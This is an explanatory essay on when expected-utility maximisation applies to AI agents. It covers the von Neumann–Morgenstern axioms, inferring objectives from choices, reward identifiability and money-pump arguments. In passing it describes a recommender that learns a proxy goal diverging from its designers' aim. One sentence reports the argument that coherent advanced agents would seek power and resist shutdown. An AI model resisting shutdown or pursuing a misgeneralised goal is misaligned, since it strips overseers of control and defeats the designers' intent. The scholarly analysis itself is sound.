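# When expected-utility maximisation applies to AI agents whose preferences may differ from their objectives

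## What is expected utility, and how does it differ from an objective and a reward?

Expected utility measures how good an option is when its outcome is uncertain. To calculate it, one assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds the results. Expected-utility theory holds that a rational agent chooses an option with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. Economists use the theory to explain the demand for insurance, among other things, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to describe software agents that pursue goals.

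Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces the idea of expected utility to the 1654 letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat, in which Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. But most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150, which also averages $100, and this preference does not seem irrational. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should instead maximise the average utility of their total wealth. He took utility to be the logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. For someone whose total wealth would end up at either $50 or $150, the gamble is worth only about as much as $87 for certain.

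Bernoulli gave everyone the same utility function. If agents may value outcomes differently, and the outcomes need not be money, their utilities must be determined another way. The economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" doubted that this was possible. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their challenge with drinks. If a person chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit the choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. Averages of such numbers would be meaningless, because another set that fits the choices equally well could reverse the ranking of two gambles. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern sought an exact description of how an individual tries to obtain the most utility. Their answer, which Frank Ramsey had anticipated in 1926, was to consider preferences between gambles as well as between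 the outcomes themselves.

### The axioms and the theorem

A preference is a comparison between two options: the agent ranks one above the other, or it ranks them level and is indifferent. An outcome is a full account of what results, including everything the agent cares about. It can be as small as a cup of tea or as large as the whole course of an AI agent's actions and their effects, which is how Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, treats it. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. If a lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, outcome o₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its expected utility is

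EU(L) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + … = Σ pᵢ × u(oᵢ)

where u is the utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome.

The theorem starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries and four conditions on them, called axioms, rather than from this formula. An agent that delivers machine parts can illustrate all four.

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It has some ranking of 50 parts for certain against an even chance of 0 or 120.
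- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C. If it prefers rail to road and road to sea, it prefers rail to sea.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. If the agent prefers 50 parts to 40, it also prefers a coin toss for 50 parts or nothing to a coin toss for 40 parts or nothing.
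- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it ranks some mixture of A and C level with B. There is some probability at which a chance of 120 parts, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as a sure 50.

How strong the axioms are depends partly on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes, because the agent has to pick something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may have made no such judgement. Continuity can also look too strong. Many people would say they would accept no risk of death for $10, yet they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that a trader can exploit an agent that breaks them, though philosophers dispute how much that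 argument shows.

Preferences that satisfy all four axioms are called coherent. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences are coherent if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries that includes every mixture of its members. It also assumes that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to a simple lottery with the same final probabilities.

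We can find an agent's u by working backwards from its choices. We first set the utility of 0 parts at 0 and the utility of 120 parts at 1. We then offer the agent a choice between 50 parts for certain and a lottery that yields 120 parts with probability p and nothing otherwise, and adjust p until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent at p = 0.6, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the utility of 50 parts must also be 0.6.

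The choice of 0 and 1 for the two end points was arbitrary, like the choice of 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. Any function of the form a × u + b, with a greater than zero, represents the same preferences. Apart from this choice of unit and zero point, the function is unique. "Twice as much utility" therefore has no meaning, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 (in Fahrenheit the two readings are 68 and 50). Comparisons of differences, however, are the same on every scale. If the step from 0 to 50 parts is worth more than the step from 50 to 120 on one scale, it is worth more on all of them.

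### One objective, two utility functions

Suppose that the agent's objective, the thing it is trying to bring about, is delivered parts. It can send a shipment by a reliable route, which delivers 50 parts for certain, or by a risky one, which has an even chance of delivering 0 or 120. What it chooses depends on its utility function:

| Utility of n parts | Reliable route: sure 50 | Risky route: even chance of 0 or 120 | Choice |
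|---|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 120 = 60 | Risky |
| √n | √50 ≈ 7.07 | ½ × √0 + ½ × √120 ≈ 5.48 | Reliable |

Both rows have the same objective but different utility functions. An agent with either function always prefers more parts to fewer, so only choices involving lotteries can show which function it has. If its utility equals the number of parts, the agent is indifferent between a sure 50 parts and a 42% chance of 120. If its utility is the square root of that number, it needs a chance of about 65% to be indifferent. The square-root agent is indifferent between the risky route and a sure 30 parts.

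A utility function therefore reflects both what the agent wants and its attitude to risk. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that keeps $100 rather than stake it on a 10% chance of $1,000. The theory accommodates this agent by assigning $100 a higher utility than the gamble's expected utility, with no separate term for caution. The essay also warns against treating utilities as a measure of well-being, since they describe decisions. The axioms don't settle whether an agent that cares only about parts has any good reason to count them by their square root.

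The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. A controller that looks up its response to each pair of lotteries in a stored table has a utility function if the responses are coherent, even though no utilities appear in its code. The same is true of Leonard Savage's later theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences instead of taking the probabilities as given. Buchak cites the philosopher Lyle Zynda's example of an agent whose preferences exactly match those of an expected-utility maximiser, even though its beliefs violate the laws of probability and it follows some other rule. Saying that an agent acts as if it maximised u describes the pattern of its preferences, which many different mechanisms could produce.

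### Displayed preferences, objectives and rewards

Saying that an AI system "wants" something can conflate four different things. Its displayed preferences are the ranking of options that its choices or answers show, whatever causes them. Its objective is what it is trying to bring about. The reward function is the rule that scores its behaviour during training. The designer's objective is what its builders meant it to achieve.

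Levine discusses a content recommender whose designers intend it to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by the time users spend on the platform. Material that leaves people angry, anxious, misinformed or addicted can then score well because it holds their attention. If the designers train the recommender on this score, its reward function (time spent) differs from their objective (benefit to users).

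The recommender's own objective may differ from both. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, a method that scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward. Levine notes that the agent often does not adopt this reward as its own goal, especially when it is used in conditions unlike those of its training. Suppose that users in the training data finish nearly every video they start. A recommender could then do very well by maximising the number of videos started. If it learns this aim, and users after release start many videos but abandon them, it will keep pursuing starts while the minutes watched fall.

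The recommender's displayed preferences can also differ from its objective. If it wrongly predicts that a certain user will start more cooking videos than football videos, it will recommend cooking. An observer sees a preference for cooking over football, but the objective doesn't include cooking, and recommending football would have served it better. Levine describes a similar case in which a delivery drone has a harmless goal but sets a pizza down in traffic, because a mislabelled map makes it falsely believe that a highway is the destination.

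The theorem's utility function represents the agent's preferences. If the observer treats the videos as outcomes, and the recommender's choices between lotteries over them are coherent, the theorem supplies a function that gives cooking more utility than football. That function need not resemble starts, minutes or benefit. A reward function also assigns numbers, but developers choose it before training and use it to shape the agent, whereas the theorem derives a utility function from preferences the agent already has.

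### Utility as a summary and utility as a measure

Many decision theorists regard utility as only a convenient summary of preferences. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, calls this view constructivist and contrasts it with realism. Realists take utility to be a quantity in its own right, such as the strength of an agent's desire for an outcome or the degree to which the outcome satisfies its desires. Some views lie between the two, such as functionalism, which holds that utility is psychologically real but partly defined by its role in preferences.

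Thoma's example is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year has a utility of 200 if the boat proves seaworthy and 20 if it does not, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, going has an expected utility of ½ × 200 + ½ × 20 = 110, so the agent should go. For a realist this is advice, because the agent can consult the strength of her desires, do the sum and act on it without asking whether her preferences satisfy any axioms. For a constructivist the figures 200, 20 and 100 exist only because her preferences already have a certain structure, which includes ranking the boat above home, so she learns nothing new about that ranking from the sum.

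The instruction "maximise expected utility" means something different on each reading. On the constructivist reading, it amounts to "have coherent preferences". An agent with coherent preferences only has to act on them, and without coherent preferences it has no utility function to maximise. On the realist reading, coherence is not enough because, as Buchak points out, an agent could maximise the expectation of some function without maximising the expectation of its own utility function.

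Suppose a programming error reverses the parts agent's final comparison, so that it always picks the option with the fewest parts on average. Its preferences still satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function equal to minus the number of parts. The agent maximises expected utility perfectly if utility only summarises its preferences, but does as badly as it can at every choice if utility measures how well its ends are served. A constructivist may reply that an agent that always picks fewer parts is not really trying to deliver parts. That reply is fair when behaviour is the only evidence, but harder to maintain when an engineer can read the code and find a planner that searches for ways to deliver parts, followed by a comparison with the wrong sign.

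The usual argument from the theorem to the rule has the same gap. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the argument in steps: a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms; preferences that satisfy the axioms fit some utility function; that function is the agent's true utility function; therefore a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the second step, but no theorem establishes the third. A constructivist can define the true utility function as the one that fits, but a realist has to argue that they are the same.

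If an agent's preferences rank options by how well they serve its objective, the choice between the readings matters little. There is particular reason to doubt that an AI agent's preferences will match its objective, because its reward function, its learned goal and the choices it makes in different settings can all differ from one another. When is it rational for an agent to maximise expected utility if its preferences may not capture what it is trying to achieve, or what its designers built it to achieve? And what does the answer imply for how people build such agents?

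## What can an agent's choices tell us about its objective?

To judge whether an agent's preferences serve its objective, an observer has to identify both, usually from the agent's choices. How much the observer can learn from those choices depends partly on what a preference is, and philosophers and economists disagree about this.

### Preference as choice and preference as a state of mind

On the behavioural view, which is common in economics, saying that an agent prefers tea to coffee means only that it chooses tea, or would choose it, when it can have either. On the mentalist view, which most philosophers of decision theory hold, a preference is a mental state that helps cause the choice, such as a stronger desire for tea or a judgement that tea is better all things considered. Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, sets out the usual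 complaint against the behavioural view, which is that if preferring is just choosing, an agent's preferences can't explain its choices.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that even people who want psychological explanations should take the behavioural view. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each day. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for a meeting on the second day. If a decision theorist lists the outcomes as "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", her choices are inconsistent. Indifference doesn't explain them either, because she would have chosen the same drinks even if they had been slightly harder to find. To make her preferences consistent, the theorist needs more detailed outcomes, such as drinking tea on the day of an important meeting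 when there is plenty left for the flatmate.

The flatmate's explanation mentions only two general attitudes, a liking for the taste of coffee and a wish to be calm. A preference between two detailed outcomes explains much less. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says that she "preferred it", we still don't know whether the new card was prettier or completed a set. We could find out by looking for features that the cards she picks have in common, and we can do that whether or not her preferences are mental states. Thoma adds that people often form no attitude to a detailed outcome. Someone who makes coffee while half asleep may think only of coffee, yet her choices over many mornings may be consistent. A mentalist has to credit her with an evaluation she never made. The behavioural view covers her without that assumption, and it also covers the rats and pigeons to which researchers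 have applied decision theory.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics who takes preferences to be total comparative evaluations, replies that the theory is an idealisation that can be accurate enough for a particular task. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma accepts this but sees no guarantee that an agent has any attitudes at the level of detail where its choices become consistent.

Mentalists have a stronger case about beliefs. For example, the recommender's mistaken suggestion of cooking videos does not show that it values cooking above football. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2021) concedes that a behavioural theory needs a limited mentalism about the options an agent chooses between. The theory has to describe those options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, but it can still treat preference itself as a pattern of choice.

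On the behavioural view, researchers can measure a language model's displayed preferences without first deciding whether it has desires. But on either view, they must still infer its objective by looking for an aim that would produce its pattern of choices.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses a robot that only twitches to illustrate one obstacle to inferring an agent's objective from its choices. If each outcome is a complete history of the world, including the robot's movements, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the robot twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. The robot perfectly maximises the expected value of this function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made this observation before Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do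 not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends it to every object in the universe.

The construction works because complete histories do not repeat. Choices conflict only when they rank the same outcomes in incompatible ways, and here every choice leads to a new outcome. The function also cannot predict the robot's next twitch, because we have to know the twitch before we can write the function down. Saying that an agent maximises utility therefore rules out no behaviour until we restrict what counts as an outcome.

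Suppose an agent always chooses to deliver 50 parts over 40 in the morning, and 40 over 50 in the afternoon. If outcomes are defined only by the number of parts delivered, the agent has no utility function unless it is indifferent between 40 and 50. If outcomes also include the time of day, it does have one. Leaving out the time is a substantive assumption about what the agent cares about, and the observer has to supply it.

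The reply to Shah accepts that having a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed, but argues that if it is useful for us to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to us. Modelling the twitching robot this way isn't useful, because its utility function is no shorter than a list of its twitches. "It maximises the number of parts delivered" is short, and it lets us predict which route an agent will take in a town it has never visited. This suggests a natural rule of crediting an agent with the simplest objective that fits its behaviour.

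### Separating goals from competence

The rule fails if the agent may be bad at pursuing its objective. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. R is the agent's own objective, not a score that developers used in training, and it assigns a score to each action in each situation. The planner, which contains all the agent's skill and biases, turns R into a policy that specifies the agent's action in each situation. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both R and p from it.

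Suppose that a parts agent can ship by rail, which delivers 50 parts, or by sea, which delivers 30, and it always ships by rail. At least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for rail | Reward for sea | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest reward | 50 | 30 | Rail |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest reward | −50 | −30 | Rail |
| Fixed habit: takes rail whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Rail |

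In the first row, the agent wants to deliver parts and is good at it. In the second, it wants to deliver as few as possible and is as bad at that as it could be. In the third, it has no goal. Further observation can't distinguish the first two accounts, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the agent's choice in every situation unchanged. Nor can it rule out the habit account if the habit covers the agent's whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

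These accounts make the same predictions but imply different ways to help the agent. A faster train serves the agent in the first row but frustrates the agent in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a helper could do because of this ambiguity. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function that fits the evidence and under which the policy falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could produce.

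We cannot identify the right account by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying an account's planner to its reward produces the policy, so no account can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit account is almost as simple as the policy, because it adds only an instruction to ignore the reward. Even if the shortest program for the agent's choices is a search for the route that delivers the most parts, we can label the whole search a habit and add almost nothing to its length. The anti-rational account is barely more complex than the rational one, because it adds only two minus signs.

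A reasonable account of a human being is probably longer than any of these, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people paid, but a full account would also need what they would have paid without the bias.

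Confusing R with −R only requires a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length. An account's simplicity depends on the language, and one could design a language that encodes the correct account as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages. Their claim that a reasonable account of a human is more complex than the human's policy is less secure, since it is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments.

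### Many reward functions, one policy

Now suppose that the observer knows the agent is perfectly rational. Working backwards from its policy to its reward function, a task called inverse reinforcement learning, still has many solutions. Andrew Ng and colleagues described an important family of them in 1999, known as potential shaping. Let s be the agent's current situation, a its action and s′ the situation that follows. Let γ (gamma) be a discount factor between 0 and 1, by which we multiply a reward for each step of delay. Then choose any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward function:

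R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms pay the agent for entering a situation and charge it for leaving. Over a whole course of action that starts in s₀, they come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each payment cancels the charge that follows it. (This requires that Φ be bounded if the process never ends, or zero where it does end.) The total for every policy changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

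Suppose the parts agent travels from a depot to a junction and on to a factory, and γ is 0.9. Under R it receives 10 for the last step and nothing before, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now set Φ to 5 at the junction and 0 elsewhere. Under R′ the agent receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for reaching the junction and 10 − 5 = 5 for reaching the factory, so the trip is again worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. We can't tell from the trip whether the agent cares only about the factory or also about the junction. But starting at the junction instead of the depot would raise its total from 9 to 10 under R and lower it from 9 to 5 under R′.

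Offering the agent lotteries over whole courses of action would not show which of two objectives it has if they differ only by potential shaping, because shaping only changes how the utility of each course is divided among its steps.

An optimal policy reveals even less about the reward function, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more if its mistakes follow a known pattern. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it picks the best one. It makes large mistakes less often than small ones, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much value it loses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that this agent's policy determines its reward function up to potential shaping and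 moving reward between an action's possible results without changing their average. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes exactly which reward functions share the same optimal policies.

Similar limits apply to other kinds of agents and settings. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds a version of potential shaping for agents that do not discount delay at a constant rate. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results to much more general sets of situations and actions, where potential shaping is still possible and the rewards in situations the agent never reaches can be anything. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching an optimal agent in many environments can remove some of the ambiguity about its reward.

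### Assumptions that make inference possible

People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions could not have come from observation alone, so an AI system that infers human preferences needs normative assumptions too.

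Boltzmann rationality is a common assumption about how an agent's choices relate to its objective. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If β is above zero, the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, which rules out both an agent that acts against its objective and one that acts from fixed habit whatever its objective. The observer also has to know β to infer how strong a preference is. A user who picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time may like them slightly more and choose carefully, or like them much more and choose carelessly. The assumption also fails when errors are systematic, since someone who loses at chess every evening would seem to want to lose.

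Inferring people's objectives from their choices is also difficult because people are often still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that watches a learner and tries to infer its reward function. The predictor might be a film recommender and the learner a user who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The user experiences how good each film is, but the recommender observes only which films the user picks. What the recommender can infer about the user's reward function depends on how the user learns.

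The user may have "no regret". Regret here is the total enjoyment a user has missed by not always picking the best genre, and a no-regret user's average regret per film shrinks towards zero. With such a user, the recommender can use a simple rule and assume that the best genre is the one the user has just picked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the recommender's total loss under this rule is at most one unit more than the bound on the user's own regret. But they also prove that no method can reliably recover how much the user likes each genre. One user might rate thrillers 10 and comedies 9, and another might rate them 10 and 1. If both know their favourite from the start, both pick thrillers every time, so no recommender can tell them apart.

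The user may instead be Boltzmann-rational, with estimates of the rewards that approach the true values over time. The recommender can then infer the rewards from how often the user picks each genre. If β is 1 and the user picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the estimated difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. Choice frequencies depend only on differences between rewards, so the recommender must also assume a fixed sum for all the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method has a small error over time. They extend it to tasks in which the user's situation changes, giving less weight to errors in situations the user has rarely entered. They conjecture a bound on the difference between the choice probabilities implied by the inferred rewards and those implied by the true rewards.

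Both guarantees assume that the learner improves in a particular way. The theorems do not show that any actual person or AI agent does.

### Choices and written instructions as evidence

People can also say what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people's choices or their words better guide an AI agent that acts for them. They analysed results from 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries with money prizes, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent their preferences. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The AI's decisions could determine a person's bonus, which gave people a reason to write useful instructions. Participants did not know that Ellis and Huang would use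 their second set of choices to score the AI.

The copy that saw the choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for the copy that read the instructions. The difference is statistically significant but small, and a copy with no information about the person scored 65%. Seeing two earlier choices was enough to predict as well as reading the instructions, if those choices came from the harder questions or the ones designed to test for departures from expected-utility theory. A standard expected-utility model, fitted to each person's first 13 choices with an allowance for error, scored 75%.

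Most of the gap comes from people's difficulty in describing their preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's 13 choices, a copy that followed those instructions scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the score of the copy that saw the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's.

The copy that saw people's choices had the greatest advantage over the copy that read their instructions when people often departed from expected-utility theory. Some questions offered a sure prize or an 80% chance of a larger one, and then a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. Both probabilities in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so by the independence axiom a person should choose the same prize both times. Many people take the sure prize in the first pair but choose the larger prize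 in the second. People could be inconsistent in this way up to four times. For each inconsistency, accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower for the copy that read the instructions and 2.6 points lower for the copy that saw the choices. The two copies did about equally well for people with no inconsistencies. Ellis and Huang suggest that preferences that depart from the theory have more dimensions and so are harder to put into words.

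Results also varied between people. Choices were the better guide for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, 56% of people picked the more accurate copy to act for them, which is not significantly better than guessing. Ellis and Huang obtained similar main results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The experiment used people's later choices as the correct answers, so it shows that the preferences people display in one set of lotteries help to predict those they display in another, very similar set. If a person made the same mistake in both sets, the AI scored a point for repeating it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices conflict, for example when someone plans to save but keeps spending.

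One response is to accept a preference as genuine only when the agent's choices and words agree. According to Buchak, Bermúdez objects that this leads to a regress. An agent whose choices and words disagree has to decide which to endorse. That decision requires another considered preference, and the agent's choices and words may disagree about that one too. In the experiment, the two copies of Claude made different predictions in 25% of cases. When Claude received both kinds of evidence, its prediction agreed with the written instructions in 67% of those cases. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 49% of the cases where its own two copies differed. Ellis and Huang think that differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models may explain this gap.

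## Do money pumps show that an agent must maximise expected utility?

We may be able to predict some of the structure of an agent's preferences even if we can't tell what it is trying to achieve. Many writers on AI safety argue that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, because any other agent can suffer pointless losses. Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on the website Arbital.

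One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), states the argument as follows:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
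3. Therefore, we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

People who accept the conclusion often go on to argue that such agents will probably seek power and resist being shut down, so it matters a good deal whether the premises are true.

### Exploiting a cycle of preferences

The usual evidence for the first premise is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it with something it ranks below what it could have kept. Suppose that the parts agent prefers rail (A) to road (B), road to sea (C), and sea to rail. It has no utility function, because the utility of rail would have to be higher than itself. The agent holds a rail contract, and a broker charges a fee of 1 for each trade:

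| Trade | Contract after the trade | Total fees |
|---|---|---|
| Rail for sea | Sea | 1 |
| Sea for road | Road | 2 |
| Road for rail | Rail | 3 |

If each preference is strong enough that the agent will pay a fee of 1 to trade, it accepts all three trades. It ends with the contract it started with and is 3 poorer, and the broker can repeat the trades. The agent can also lose something other than money. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time in taxis.

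The standard money pump assumes an agent that treats each trade as if it were the last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that an agent could look at the whole series of trades first. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts that the standard pump is unconvincing for this reason. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he requires that the agent know every offer in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality.

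An agent with this knowledge can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account in its earlier ones. It predicts that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with rail and 3 poorer, while refusing the second would leave it with sea and 1 poorer. It prefers sea, so it makes only the first trade. The pump fails because the agent pays only once and ends up with a contract that it prefers to its original one.

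Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" defeats this agent as well. The broker makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the agent accepts one. The first offer is to keep the rail contract for a fee of 1, the second is to swap it for road at no charge, and the third is to swap it for sea at no charge. An agent that refuses all three keeps rail for nothing. Reasoning backwards, the agent starts with the last offer:

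| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Sea | Rail | Accept |
| Second | Road | Sea, through the third offer | Accept |
| First | Rail, 1 poorer | Road, through the second offer | Accept |

The agent pays 1 for a contract it could have kept for free, although it knew everything the broker would do. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which it pays over $1,000,000.

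The argument still assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed, and that if it prefers one option to another, it will pay at least some small amount for it. It also assumes that the agent doesn't treat "rail when I could have had it for free" as a different outcome from "rail". Gustafsson defends this last assumption on the grounds that we should distinguish two outcomes only if an agent can rationally prefer one to the other. Without some such limit, we could make any sequence of choices consistent by redescribing the outcomes, as with the robot that only twitches.

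The most disputed assumption is decision-tree separability, as Gustafsson calls it. It implies that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has already passed up. An agent that resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and kept to that plan, would keep its rail contract without paying anything. Gustafsson argues against this "resolute" approach. It has an obvious drawback here, because at the third offer the agent must keep rail when it would rather have sea. But a commenter on Thornley's essay points out that capable agents may need to bind their later choices for other reasons. For example, a stranded traveller may get a lift only if the driver can predict that she will pay him afterwards, when she no longer needs his help.

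### What the theorems prove

Thornley mainly objects that no theorem states the first premise of the coherence argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that agents that violate its axioms have no utility function, but not that they will suffer any loss. The same is true of Savage's theorem and a similar result by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey.

Other results that writers cite do concern losses, but they cover less than the premise requires. "Dutch book" arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. For example, if someone thinks heads has a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7, she will value a bet that returns 0.8 apples either way at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, and will give up a whole apple for it. These arguments constrain her beliefs but do not rule out preferences that violate the axioms.

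Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility. It implies that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the coherence argument is meant to establish. Yudkowsky calls Wald's theorem the real argument for expected utility, and describes his own demonstrations as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

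Several commenters complained that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One takes the phrase to cover any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property, a definition that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem clearly meets. The commenter compares Thornley's title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley is happy for others to use the phrase loosely, but argues that the theorems it then covers don't support the first premise, so the argument fails either way. One could still defend the premise with money pumps, one axiom at a time, provided that the pumps' extra assumptions are true of advanced agents.

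### Completeness

Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even if it always has to pick something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. This is a preferential gap, in which the agent prefers neither option and slightly improving one of them does not create a preference. We can test for a gap by watching choices, so even people who think of preferences as dispositions to choose can draw the distinction.

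Suppose the parts agent supplies a northern and a southern factory. It prefers one delivery to another only if neither factory gets fewer parts and at least one gets more. Let A be 50 parts for the north, A− be 49 parts for the north, and B be 50 parts for the south. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between A and B and between A− and B. No utility function fits these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A−, yet A must have more utility than A−.

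Nau proves in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that a set of expected utilities can still represent preferences that satisfy every axiom on a standard list except completeness. The parts agent has two expected utilities, one that counts northern parts and one that counts southern parts. It prefers one option to another when neither count is lower and at least one is higher.

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B and then to swap B for A−. Since the agent does not prefer A to B or B to A−, it may accept both trades. The northern factory then gets 49 parts instead of 50, with no gain to the southern factory. Thornley calls this a single-souring pump because A− is a slightly worse version of A.

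Unlike the cyclic agent, this agent can refuse either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. If it has traded A for B, it will then refuse A− and keep B. Its preferences stay the same, and it does not end up with anything it ranks below what it could have had.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if it knows the offers in advance, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y. This conflicts with its preferences only if it also prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. The agent would have foreseen this by backward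 induction and kept X.

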